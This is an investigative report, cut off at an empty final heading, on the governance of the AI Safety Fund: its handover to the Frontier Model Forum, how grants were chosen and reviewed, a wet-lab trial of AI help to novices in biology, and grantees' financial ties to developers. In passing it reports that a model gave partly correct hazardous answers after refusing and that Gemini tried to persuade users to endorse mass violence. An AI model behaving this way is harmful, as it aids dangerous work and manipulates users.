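Meridian Institute announced on 12 May 2025 that it would wind down. That date comes from Meridian's own notice, although the Forum puts the announcement in June. Meridian blamed a financial crisis caused by a decline in new work and a poor funding environment for American non-profits. Its board chair, Kevin Cavanaugh, said that recent policy changes had worsened an already difficult financial position and that the organisation was "out of runway".

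Meridian planned to lay off most of its staff and finish closing by the end of September. Its board put Laurie Ristino, its general counsel, in charge of the closure. She and her colleagues would complete existing contracts and look for other organisations to take over some projects, if this was feasible and helped Meridian's partners. The notice did not mention the AI Safety Fund. *Our Legacy of Impact*, a page introducing Meridian Institute's preserved website, describes the organisation as no longer active.

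None of these reasons involved AI, and there is no sign that the companies pushed Meridian out. The closure forced them to find a new manager, but they could have hired another outside non-profit. Instead, they handed the fund to their own association. It's not public who made this decision, whether the philanthropic partners agreed to it, or whether anyone considered an alternative.

The Forum was acting as manager within about a month. In its 13 June update on the two biosecurity benchmarks, it referred to "our grant-making work" and gave one of its own email addresses, beginning with the fund's initials, for questions. The update did not mention the second-round applicants, who had been waiting since January. While Meridian was in charge, the Forum said that Meridian Prime administered the fund independently. The Forum now says that it manages the fund directly, though it still calls the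 research independent.

### Who made the final choices in the second round

The second round took about eleven months from the biosecurity deadline to the announcement of the winners, and the handover came in the middle.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 and 31 January 2025 | Deadlines for proposals, under Meridian |
| 12 May 2025 | Meridian announces that it will close |
| 13 June 2025 | The Forum writes about the fund's grants as its own work |
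| End of September 2025 | Meridian's planned date for finishing its affairs |
| November 2025 | The Forum awards the grants |
| 11 December 2025 | The Forum names the grantees |

The clearest evidence of who chose the grantees is in the Frontier Model Forum's annual report. The Forum wrote that the fund had awarded the first round, but that "the FMF awarded the second round" in November 2025. The change suggests that the Forum considered the second decision its own. But "awarded" could mean that the Forum chose the projects, or only that it signed the agreements for projects someone else had chosen. The Forum did not clear this up in December, when it credited the selection to "a rigorous review process" and named no reviewers.

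Several accounts would fit the dates:

- Meridian finished the review before it closed, and the Forum completed the paperwork. Meridian had all the proposals for more than three months before it announced its closure, which is long enough to judge about a hundred of them. The later delay would then come from moving the money and drawing up new agreements.
- Meridian's evaluators ranked the proposals, and the Forum decided which ones to fund.
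- Meridian had not got far, and the Forum carried out most of the review itself between June and November.

It seems most likely that Meridian's evaluators ranked the projects and the Forum made the final choice, because each organisation had months to do its part, but this is a guess. It is more certain that the Forum, which was managing the money by then, could have refused a project Meridian had recommended, unless the terms of the transfer required it to accept Meridian's choices.

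The delay also harmed the research, because applicants had designed their projects around the models available in January 2025, and by December developers had replaced many of them. An administrator with more secure finances might have avoided this, so financial stability matters as well as independence from the companies.

### Who governs and pays for the Forum

At the end of 2025 the Frontier Model Forum listed six members of the operating board that oversees Chris Meserole, its executive director:

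| Company | Board member | Post | Among the fund's listed supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML | No |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs | Yes |
| Google | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind | Yes |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director of AI Policy and Governance | No |
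| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer | Yes |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy | Yes |

Amazon and Meta are not among the fund's listed supporters, but they now have seats on the board of the organisation that runs it. The philanthropic partners paid into the fund and have no seats. At least four of the six board members work in policy or public affairs, where part of the job is to worry about new regulation, so they are more alert than most people to the interest that all the companies share. The board may well leave grant decisions to Meserole and his staff, but the Forum has not published a rule requiring this.

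The Forum's operating revenue, which comes from members' fees, was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, so the second round of grants, at more than $5.2 million, exceeded its revenue in either year. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a company that joins must commit to supporting the Forum's safety work financially for at least three years. This gives the staff some security, but the companies still fund their salaries. Meridian had clients in many fields, so losing one would ordinarily have hurt it less than losing its members would hurt the Forum.

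The Frontier Model Forum was supposed to take advice from outsiders. *Our purpose*, its launch text, set out the founding companies' promise of an advisory board with a diversity of backgrounds. In September 2024 the Forum still said it expected advice from a global board that would include academics and civil society. By September 2026 it had removed the sentence about the board from its description of its governance. The annual report lists no such board, and none of these documents shows that one was ever set up.

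### The argument over direct management

The Forum's staff are much closer to the technical problems than Meridian's were. A notice on an unofficial copy of the AI Safety Fund's old website makes this argument, citing the Forum's close connection to developers and its ability to match research spending to new safety priorities. The copy's origin is uncertain, so the wording may not be authentic, but the argument is plausible. The Forum holds bi-monthly meetings on biological risk for experts from inside and outside the companies. These meetings helped it write briefs on how to classify biological safety tests, how much of the results to publish, and when a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards. People who do this work know which tests are missing, and developers are more likely to use a test that answers a question they have.

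The people who know the companies' needs best are also likely to share the companies' view of which problems deserve money. The tobacco lawyers, too, had most of their influence over the choice of projects. While Meridian ran the fund, someone outside the industry could at least choose a project the companies disliked. Under direct management, applicants must send their plans to the companies' own association, and some may soften a proposal before anybody asks them to.

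The Forum could also share its technical knowledge without making the final decision, by advising an outside panel on what developers need, much as the sponsors do at the Health Effects Institute. That knowledge is therefore a good reason to consult the Forum, but a weaker reason to let it choose the grantees.

The best evidence in the Forum's favour is that SecureBio received a second-round grant after its virology benchmark had embarrassed three of the funders. An association that wanted only research its members were comfortable with would probably not have funded SecureBio again. But how much credit the Forum deserves depends on who picked the project. If Meridian's evaluators had already recommended it, the Forum could have kept SecureBio out only by overruling them, which is harder to do quietly than leaving it off a new list. Nobody outside the process knows what was in the roughly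 90 proposals that failed.

### The remaining money

The Forum plans to spend the fund's remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks" in AI safety and security. It usually gives the fund's size as more than $10 million, but put it at $12 million in its annual report. The first round took $4 million and the second $5.2 million, which leaves at most $2.8 million before Meridian's fees and other running costs. Meserole wrote in the same report that the Forum and the fund had allocated more than $10 million. If that figure includes running costs, less than $2 million remains, enough for about four grants of the second round's average size.

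There is no sign that the Forum had awarded any of this money by August 2026, when its page on the fund still listed only two grant rounds. In June 2026, the latest item in the Forum's *Updates* was a February report on how the companies share information about threats. The Forum has not published a call for the narrow projects or explained how it will choose them.

How the fund chooses grantees will matter more than the small sum suggests. When a funder defines a problem very narrowly, only a few teams can do the work, so whoever defines the "bottleneck" nearly chooses the grantee. The fund could end up giving out the last of its money much as it did the first, by approaching researchers itself, but this time without an outside administrator.

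### Records that would show who decided

Most of the uncertainty comes from documents that probably exist but are not public:

- Meridian's scores and recommendations for the second round, with dates. If a list from before June 2025 matches the 11 winners, Meridian in effect made the choice.
- The agreement that transferred the fund to the Forum. It should show who had authority over the pending proposals and whether the philanthropic partners consented.
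- The Forum's charter, and its board minutes from June to November 2025. These would show whether company representatives voted on individual grants or saw the list before it was final.
- The names of the advisory committee's members and the grant evaluators, with the final terms of reference for the technical review.
- The conflict-of-interest policy, with any declarations that evaluators made under it and a note of who stepped aside from which decision.
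- The signed grant agreements, which would name the organisation that made each award.

Tax filings could help a little, because American non-profits have to list their larger grants each year. They would show which organisation paid a grantee, but not who picked the project. If Meridian told some of the more than 100 applicants in the spring of 2025 that they had won or lost, those applicants' emails would settle much of the question without any help from the Forum.

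## Which questions could be asked and who could hold back the results

The AI Safety Fund's calls specified what researchers should propose, and whoever picked the grantees could choose only among the proposals that arrived. A funder can also influence research by holding back results it dislikes. The fund has made its calls public, but not its terms for publishing results.

### What the biosecurity call invited

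In its biosecurity call of November 2024, Meridian Prime gave six examples of research it might support:

- evaluations for evasion and obfuscation
- risk assessment of biodesign tools, which are specialised AI programs for designing proteins and other biological parts
- evaluation of models' abilities as research assistants
- evaluations of pathogen acquisition
- unlearning hazardous information from model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned
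- tamper resistance for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download

Four of these areas concern what AI systems can do, and the two about weights concern safeguards. Applicants could also suggest other topics in the field. Universities, non-profits, independent researchers and "mission-driven" companies could apply for up to $600,000 for projects lasting a year or less.

Meridian Prime invited unfavorable results by asking for benchmarks and uplift studies in several of the areas. These methods are the most likely to show that a funder's product is dangerous, and the tobacco companies' lawyers would have left them out. The area on open-weight models was less awkward for the funders because they kept the weights of their most capable models private, so bad results there would mostly have concerned competitors such as Meta.

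The judging criteria favoured research that developers could use. Evaluators were to judge a project's impact by its potential to improve safety measures and by how practical its results would be. A researcher who only wanted to show that a company's safeguards had failed could argue that exposing a failure helps to fix it, but someone offering a new tool would have had an easier case to make. Other criteria discouraged secrecy by requiring applicants to plan for feedback from other scientists and to justify any limits on access to their results.

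Meridian Prime also took its definition of a frontier model from the Frontier Model Forum, which defines it as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The companies' own association therefore set one limit on what the research could cover, though the limit is broad and doesn't exclude any of the companies' leading products.

### The rule on deployed models

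In April 2024, the Frontier Model Forum set a rule that the fund would pay only for research on deployed models. Meridian Prime applied this rule in two of the later calls. In the cybersecurity call, which opened on the same day as the biosecurity one, it required projects to focus on frontier models "and their deployed versions". It used the same words a month later in its call on AI agents.

The biosecurity call's eligibility rules were worded differently. They allowed work on frontier models, their applications, or relevant tools such as biodesign tools, and didn't mention deployed versions. But the relevance criterion required research to apply to frontier models and their deployment in biological contexts, so it is unclear whether an applicant could have proposed a study of an unreleased model. Meridian Prime may have loosened the rule to let in biodesign tools, or may not have meant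 to change anything. The difference probably mattered little in practice, because nobody can test an unreleased model without the developer's permission, and the call did not offer to obtain it.

There are good reasons to study only deployed models. Grantees can report on products the public already uses without revealing trade secrets, and no company has to give a fund that its rivals also support an early look at its next model. But evidence of danger is most useful, and costs the developer most, while the company is still deciding whether to release the model. Outsiders who test a model at that stage do so by arrangement with its developer, as SecureBio did with GPT-5.5. Pooling the companies' money does little to make those tests more independent.

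### Questions that fall outside

The table shows how some questions about biological risk would probably have fared under the biosecurity call.

| Question | Would it fit? |
|---|---|
| How much does a released model help a novice? | Yes |
| Is one company's model easier to misuse than another's? | Yes, though Meridian Prime did not specifically ask for comparisons |
| Does an unreleased model give dangerous help? | Unclear, and the developer would have to grant access |
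| Did a company follow its own safety policy before a release? | Probably not, because the call was for technical research |
| Should a company have delayed or withdrawn a model? | Not directly, though a technical finding could support an answer |
| Would compulsory testing before release reduce the risk? | Probably not, because this is a question about policy |
| How does the risk change over several generations of models? | Only in part, because of the one-year limit |

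Technical research is a sensible specialty for a fund of about $10 million, and other funders can support studies of company conduct and regulation. But most of the questions that fit this specialty poorly are ones that all four companies would rather avoid, so rivalry between them would not have led the fund to include those questions. None of the 11 projects that the Frontier Model Forum announced in December 2025 has a title about company conduct or release decisions, though perhaps nobody proposed such a project.

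The promise that criticism of the funders would not bar an award doesn't solve this problem. It protects applicants who hold critical views, but evaluators could have called a proposal to investigate a funder's conduct off-topic and rejected it without breaking the promise. Meridian Prime gave applicants no way to complain if they thought someone had broken it. The promise also covers only the award, but grantees with critical findings need protection when they publish.

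### The missing grant agreement

Applicants had to confirm that they could sign the fund's grant agreement if they won. Meridian Prime linked to a template on the fund's old website, under a file name that marked it as the final version for the second round. No copy of it has turned up, so several important terms are unknown:

- whether grantees could publish without permission
- whether the fund or the companies could review drafts, and for how long
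- who owned the data, benchmarks and software
- whether the fund could stop payment in a dispute over the results

The public documents only hint at who could hold back results. For example, the Forum promised early on to put results on the fund's website. In the biosecurity call, Meridian Prime preferred open licences and required each applicant to have a protocol for managing security-sensitive findings. Applicants were therefore responsible for proposing safeguards, but the requirement did not settle who would decide if a grantee wanted to publish and the fund objected. The second-round winners may also have signed different terms from those in the template, since the Forum made those awards after taking over from Meridian.

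Other funders publish such terms. The Gates Foundation's *Sample Terms and Conditions* allows grantees to delay publication for a reasonable period, but only to seek patent protection. A biosecurity fund could set the same limit, with an exception for dangerous information.

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has published its standard grant agreement for the Alignment Project, but warns applicants that the project's other funders may use agreements with different terms. The published agreement therefore may not cover a grant that a company pays for.

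### Why a safety review can also hide bad news

Biosecurity researchers can't publish everything. A study of where a model helps most with an attack is useful both to a developer who wants to block that help and to an attacker who wants to use it, so someone has to review the research for information hazards before publication. But anyone who can hold back a dangerous detail could also hold back an embarrassing conclusion and give the same reason. Outsiders can't judge that reason without seeing the material.

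In this field, the results that would most embarrass the companies are also the most likely to look dangerous to publish. A finding that AI greatly helps novices would embarrass developers and give reviewers a clear safety reason to keep it secret, while a finding of no effect would do neither. Even honest reviewers would therefore delay results unwelcome to the companies more often than welcome ones, and the published research would look more reassuring than the full set of results.

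Reviewers could partly remedy this by releasing the size of the effect promptly and restricting the details, much as Nemesys Insights did with its bacterial benchmark. The statement that novices with AI succeeded three times as often contains no instructions. It might encourage someone to try, but the case for keeping it secret is much weaker than the case for withholding a list of the steps that AI made easier.

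Requiring a written reason for any delay would help, in addition to a deadline and reviewers from outside the paying companies. If researchers register a study publicly before it starts, outsiders can at least notice when the results never appear.

### The wet-lab trial and its funding

The best-documented example of such a review comes from a trial that the Frontier Model Forum was financing with Sentinel Bio in a wet lab, where people handle physical samples. In its June 2025 update, the Forum described a large study of whether AI helps non-experts with biological tasks. An "independent advisory board" of biosafety and national security experts would review all the results before publication, and the Forum said this review would determine whether and when they came out.

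*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 18 February 2026) almost certainly reports the same study. The trial had the same two funders, used novice participants, and made the same comparison between AI and the internet alone. Most of the researchers work at Active Site, a non-profit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories.

Hong and colleagues thank the Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation for grants, but do not mention the AI Safety Fund. Packard is one of the fund's philanthropic partners, but the researchers thank it under its own name. Active Site names the same three supporters in its summary of the trial, and the Forum's June announcement listed the trial separately from the fund's projects. The fund probably did not pay for the trial, though only the grant records could rule it out.

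A trial of this size would also have been hard to fit within the biosecurity call's limits. The researchers paid participants by the hour, and 153 people attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours in total. At $15 an hour, the minimum wage in Massachusetts, where the trial took place, their pay would have come to about $340,000. That is more than half of the $600,000 limit, before any spending on staff, materials or laboratory space.

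If the fund did not pay for the trial, its grant agreement did not apply. The trial is then evidence of how the Forum handles sensitive results, not of the fund's own rules. It is still relevant because the Forum now manages the fund.

Hong and colleagues declared no competing interests. They disclosed the Forum's grant in their acknowledgements, but readers who didn't know that the Forum is an association of AI companies could easily miss that the developers of the tested models had helped pay for the test.

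### What the researchers found

Hong and colleagues recruited people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly split them into two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but not AI. The 77 in the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group.

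The participants worked without guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks, three of which stood in for the core steps of making a virus. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody made a dangerous pathogen. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

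Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% probability that the true value is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). The evidence is therefore compatible with anything from AI modestly reducing the chance of success to more than doubling it, although AI is more likely to help than not.

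| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% | 2.15 |
| Core tasks, outside forecasts | 27.0% | 12.0% | 2.25 |
| Core tasks, actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Core tasks, estimate from the model | – | – | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task, estimate from the model | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

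The trial was too small to detect effects reliably when success rates were so low. The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled the odds. The trial gives some reason to doubt that mid-2025 models had a very large effect, but it can't show that they had none.

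Other results also suggested a benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Among people who attended nearly every session, those with AI did significantly better on one of the core tasks.

### How independent the review was

The advisory board assessed the risks of publishing the trial and authorised publication. According to Hong and colleagues, the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the board. Its ten members included Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director. The Forum therefore helped decide whether the public would see a study of its members' models, which is hard to reconcile with the Forum's description of the board as independent.

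One person in ten could not have stopped publication in a simple majority vote. But Hong and colleagues do not explain how the board made decisions, and in a group that works by consensus, a single objection can cause a long delay. The board could have heard the Forum's technical advice just as well without giving it a seat.

Hong and colleagues also consulted the funders on parts of the trial's design, but gave them no authority over it. The researchers thank 15 employees of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI for help with design and operations. Some of this contact was probably necessary, since the researchers needed models without the usual filters. It still resembles the drinks companies' contact with the alcohol researchers.

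Hong and colleagues had better protection against interference, at least once the trial had begun. They registered the protocol before participants started work and the analysis plan before learning which group had done better. They later changed some details, including the success threshold for one task, but they did so before they knew the groups' results. A funder that disliked the outcome could not have quietly substituted a different main measure.

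The forecasts in the table are good evidence that the Forum did not choose this trial to get a reassuring result. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The respondents predicted that AI would more than double the success rate on the core tasks. A funder that shared this view would have expected the trial to make its members' products look dangerous.

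The companies could welcome the main result, so the board's decision to allow publication is weak evidence of what it would have done if the AI group had succeeded five times as often. Many people knew about the trial from the Forum's announcement and the survey, so it would have been hard to suppress completely, but a long delay or a vague summary would have been much easier to defend.

Hong and colleagues found no significant difference. Reporting only that would have been accurate and would have suited the companies, but they also reported a probable modest benefit and warned against treating their results as an estimate of the worst-case risk.

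The results appeared almost six months after the trial ended on 22 August 2025. Hong and colleagues don't report how much of that time the review took, and they also had a lot of data to analyse. Newer models had come out by February 2026. When developers replace models this quickly, even a reasonable delay makes an unwelcome finding easier to dismiss as out of date.

### Objections to the trial

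Critics have argued that novices are the wrong people to study. Someone with partial training may be held back by one or two gaps in their knowledge, and AI could fill those gaps long before it can guide a complete beginner through the whole process. On this view, waiting for novices to succeed would give a late warning. Others reply that novices still matter because they far outnumber experts. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (randomised controlled trial), first published by METR (2026), calls for researchers to start piloting studies of experts now.

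The participants may also have used AI badly. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More practice might have produced a larger effect. But the heaviest AI users were not clearly more successful at the one core task for which Hong and colleagues could check this, so lack of use alone may not explain the result.

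Some conditions made the tasks easier than a real attack would be. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. The tasks were harder in other ways, because participants could not ask anyone for help and had only eight weeks. An author writing for GovAI said that nobody yet knows whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

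Another study published in February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, was much less reassuring. Researchers gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, and AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The exception was a virology test with long written answers, on which novices with and without AI did about equally well. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia author, described the two studies as the most rigorous attempts yet to test the risk empirically.

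The two studies are compatible, because solving a problem on a screen is different from carrying out a procedure by hand. But they show that a funder could get a more alarming or more reassuring result by choosing which kind of study to support, without interfering with the researchers. The Forum paid for both an alarming virology benchmark and the more reassuring laboratory trial, so there is no sign that it supported only the kind that suited its members.

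### The 2026 follow-up

Active Site said it would repeat the trial as AI models and their users improved. The five lessons called for such trials every six months, but warned that rigorous long studies don't fit the companies' release schedules. They also described a shortage of skilled people, especially in operations, as a bigger obstacle than cost. If so, the shortage would limit how much more the fund could achieve with larger grants.

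A new study of novices is under way or complete. In MATS's *Active Site*, another notice for applicants to the training programme, the team expected to have a "rich dataset" from a 2026 study by the time the programme began. The data would include participants' conversations with AI, their laboratory notes and their results on individual tasks. No results have turned up, and the notice does not name the study's funders.

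The follow-up could be a harder test of the review process. The participants will presumably have used stronger models, so a large effect is more likely than in 2025. If the Forum again funds the study and has a seat on the board that authorises publication, it may have to help decide whether to release a result that none of its members would want.

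## How far grantees depend on the companies' money

A group that hopes for another grant or contract has a reason not to annoy the people who award it, whatever its agreement allows it to publish. It may soften its findings without any intervention from the funder. For example, it might leave out a comparison between companies, spend less time trying to get round a model's safeguards, or put its worst figure near the end of the report. Rules on selection and publication can't prevent this, because nobody gives an order and the researchers may sincerely think the milder wording is fairer.

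The temptation depends on how much money a grantee could lose and how easily the grantee could replace it. SecureBio and Nemesys Insights are useful cases because the AI Safety Fund has supported both more than once.

### Where the two groups' money comes from

| Type of income | SecureBio | Nemesys Insights |
|---|---|---|
| Grants from the fund or the Forum | Several; sums unpublished | At least two; sums unpublished |
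| Direct work for developers | Assessments before release, licences for its tests, lists of dangerous topics to filter out of training data; sums unpublished | An assessment of Amazon's Nova Premier; sum unpublished |
| Charitable grants | About $9.5 million recommended by Open Philanthropy, mostly not for AI work | None found |
| Grant from a company's foundation | $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation, for detection only | None found |
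| Public contracts | US government and European Commission; sums unpublished | European Commission; sum unpublished |

SecureBio has two divisions. One looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs, and the other evaluates AI models. Only the AI team has to judge the companies' products, but most of the published funding figures are for SecureBio as a whole or for its detection work.

Impala's *SECUREBIO INC*, a financial profile of the organisation, has the best overall figures. SecureBio's revenue in 2024 was $7.3 million, of which 93% was contributions and 4% ($326,249) was payment for services, up from $18,529 the year before. SecureBio reported no government grants.

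The profile does not split contributions by donor, so it does not list any grant from the fund separately from charitable money. First-round grants averaged about $333,000. If SecureBio received an average grant in 2024, and if all its payments for services came from AI developers, the grant and the payments would have totaled about $660,000, or 9% of its revenue.

The AI team probably depended on this money more than that figure suggests. SecureBio has not published the team's budget, but if, as an illustration, the team accounted for a third of the $4.3 million SecureBio spent that year, the $660,000 would have covered almost half of the team's costs.

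Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended most of the known charitable funding. Its *SecureBio — General Support* records $4 million over three years, awarded in November 2024, and lists smaller grants of $1.42 million for research and $570,000 for early warning of pathogens. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory* adds $3.43 million for the detection programme in February 2025. With the $37,000 grant for the virology test and $18,550 for an online dashboard of AI scores, the total is close to what the AI Safety Fund announced for all its grantees.

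Only $55,550 of that was specifically for AI benchmarks, although SecureBio could also spend its general support on them. Mueller and Donoughe reported in their review of 2025 that the AI team had since secured its own multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, but they did not publish the amount. The team tripled its staff that year, so it now needs much more income to stay the same size. Mueller and Donoughe described licensing tests to developers as part of a "more durable model" of funding.

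Nemesys, a private company, has published no comparable figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of its income came from the fund. It has no known charitable support, so it may depend more than SecureBio on repeat business. Its blunt figures on Amazon's Nova Premier don't establish how it would treat companies that pay into the fund, because Amazon isn't one of them.

### The OpenAI Foundation's grant

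SecureBio's largest known grant comes from a charity tied to one developer. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI, gave SecureBio's detection division $17.2 million. The division plans to use the money to cut the time between collecting a sample and getting a usable result from fourteen days to three. The grant is more than twice SecureBio's 2024 revenue and larger than the AI Safety Fund's announced total.

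SecureBio wrote that it can spend the money only on detection, and that the grant doesn't restrict what any part of the organisation can publish. The detection and AI divisions have separate leaders and budgets. These arrangements protect well against direct pressure, but the AI staff still know that the Foundation pays for some of their colleagues' work. The Foundation is also not a neutral donor, because it loses money if OpenAI's value falls.

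Other charitable money can also have ties to AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for much of Coefficient Giving's work, was an early investor in Anthropic.

### Public contracts

Governments have also begun to pay for biological evaluations. In February 2026, SecureBio (2026) announced that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop tests of biological threats, as part of a consortium led by FAR.AI. Nemesys Insights is also a member, along with SaferAI, GovAI and Equistamp. Over three years, SecureBio will supply its existing tests, write new ones, and measure how human experts perform on them. It had already won an award from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models.

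FAR.AI, SecureBio and Nemesys all received second-round grants from the AI Safety Fund, so the European contract gives three of the fund's grantees a payer whose interests differ from the companies'. A regulator that has to enforce rules on AI models needs tests that find real dangers, and relying on a lenient test would embarrass it. Its role as a payer is closer to the Environmental Protection Agency's role in the Health Effects Institute than anything in the fund's own design is.

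Public contracts may still not cover everything the work costs. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes the American, British and European agencies as small teams that rely on outside expertise. The charity gave FAR.AI $500,000 towards evaluations of whether AI models manipulate people, which FAR.AI was developing for the AI Office. Evaluators that can't find a similar donor may have to fill such gaps with developers' money.

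### Signs of softening

SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and does others for free. It never accepts payment that depends on the results, and it states in every public report whether it received funding. A developer can ask it to remove confidential business information but not an unfavourable result. These rules protect the assessment under way, but they don't stop SecureBio from hoping to be invited back.

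Two reports on OpenAI's models show how hard it is to detect that hope. OpenAI paid the costs of the GPT-5.5 assessment in April 2026, and SecureBio published its findings while the OpenAI Foundation was still considering the detection grant. SecureBio found that the model followed some refusals with partly correct answers, both in the protein-design tests and in the task about DNA suppliers' safety checks. It concluded that the possible help to expert attackers "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". However, its opening summary described the refusals as "relatively robust" and did not mention the answers that followed them, which appear only in the body of the report.

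The next assessment included a worse figure for OpenAI. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. The closing summary did not repeat the figure. In it, SecureBio thanked OpenAI's team for the opportunity and said it looked forward to more work with developers.

SecureBio reported the 66%, which a group determined to please OpenAI would have left out. The mild summaries may reflect some softening, but they may also reflect ordinary courtesy, and the experts who talked to GPT-5.5 had found it fairly cautious. Summaries are still a sensible place to look for softening, given what Lundh and colleagues found about the conclusions of sponsored medical studies. Comparing SecureBio's paid and unpaid assessments could help to separate the two explanations.

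FAR.AI has also published an unflattering result about Google, one of the fund's backers. It found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, and Google later reduced this behaviour considerably, according to Founders Pledge. But a few published criticisms can't rule out self-censorship, because outsiders can't see what a group decided not to write.

### What pooling can protect

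A company that dislikes a SecureBio report can let its own licence lapse, or give another evaluator early access to its next model, without consulting anyone. It would need help from other companies to block SecureBio's next grant from the fund. Pooling therefore protects only SecureBio's income from the fund, which is probably a small part of its total.

Some evaluators seem to treat pooled money differently from grants made directly by developers. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* says that Apollo charges developers a market rate but refuses grants from organisations it evaluates. Apollo accepted a second-round grant from the fund, although it has evaluated models made by some of the companies that pay into the fund. The fund is not a developer, so the grant doesn't break the wording of the rule. Apollo may think that pooling removes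 enough of the risk, or pooling may allow it to accept money that the rule was meant to exclude.

### The fund beside other biosecurity money

The AI Safety Fund is small by the standards of biosecurity philanthropy. Coefficient Giving wrote in its *Request for Proposals* that it expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity in 2026, about ten times what the fund announced for its whole existence.

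| Source | Amount | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, since 2023 | Over $10 million | AI safety research, including biosecurity |
| Its second-round biological projects | About $1.8 million, if all four received the average grant | Biological tests and safeguards |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Over $100 million expected | Biosecurity in general |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in company commitments | Detecting outbreaks and developing treatments |

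Most of the company support for the British lab is in kind rather than in cash. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, OpenAI is offering £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Credits can't pay a virologist's salary, and their value depends on prices the companies set. The OpenAI Foundation has also pledged at least $1 billion over a year for work that includes addressing new biological threats, according to Business Today's *OpenAI names leaders for its nonprofit arm, pledges $1 billion*.

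These sums give the fund little leverage over biosecurity as a whole. An average second-round grant of $455,000 would have been about 6% of SecureBio's 2024 revenue. But the fund may have a little more influence than its grants suggest, because its *AISF Biosecurity RFP* offered to share strong applications with other philanthropists. An applicant who displeased the fund's managers could lose an introduction to those funders as well as a grant.

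Evaluating AI models on biology is a much narrower field and may depend more on the companies. Coefficient Giving also pays for protective masks, air disinfection, policy work and training. In its work on AI and biology, it prioritizes rigorous evaluations and tests of safeguards, but it has not published how much of the $100 million these will receive. The developers whose models are evaluated are also among the main customers for the evaluations.

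Charitable money also can't buy access to an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off. Someone who wants to test OpenAI's next model therefore depends on OpenAI even if a charity pays her whole salary, while an engineer designing a better mask does not.

The companies also depend on SecureBio. All the leading developers have cited its tests, and few other groups could replace it quickly. A company that dropped SecureBio after a critical report would have to explain the change to regulators, some of whom now use SecureBio themselves. This gives an established group more freedom than a new one, which may badly need its first contract.

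### What happens as the fund runs out

The fund has little money left, so its past grantees have less reason to please it. But if it ended, researchers would have one fewer alternative to direct company contracts.

The effects may not cancel out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a frank report lowers a group's chance of another $455,000 grant from 20% to 10%, an expected loss of $45,500. Suppose it also lowers the group's chance of receiving a $300,000 contract from a developer by ten percentage points in each of the next five years, an expected loss of $150,000. When the fund closes, only the second loss remains, and it grows if the group replaces its grant with more contract work.

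The fund's decline probably changes little for SecureBio, which has charitable and public money and was increasing its paid work before the decline began. Nemesys could be more exposed, though its European contract should help. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' association, could still pay for research, since it has financed work outside the fund, such as the laboratory trial with novices. Grantees may therefore keep hoping for the Forum's money even when the fund has none left.

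The fund was never large or regular enough to give evaluators a stable income. It made two rounds of grants about a year and a half apart, which can pay for projects but not for permanent staff. A longer-lived fund would give grantees more security only if it promised them several years of money in advance, because annual renewals would leave them with another funder to please.

### What grantees could disclose

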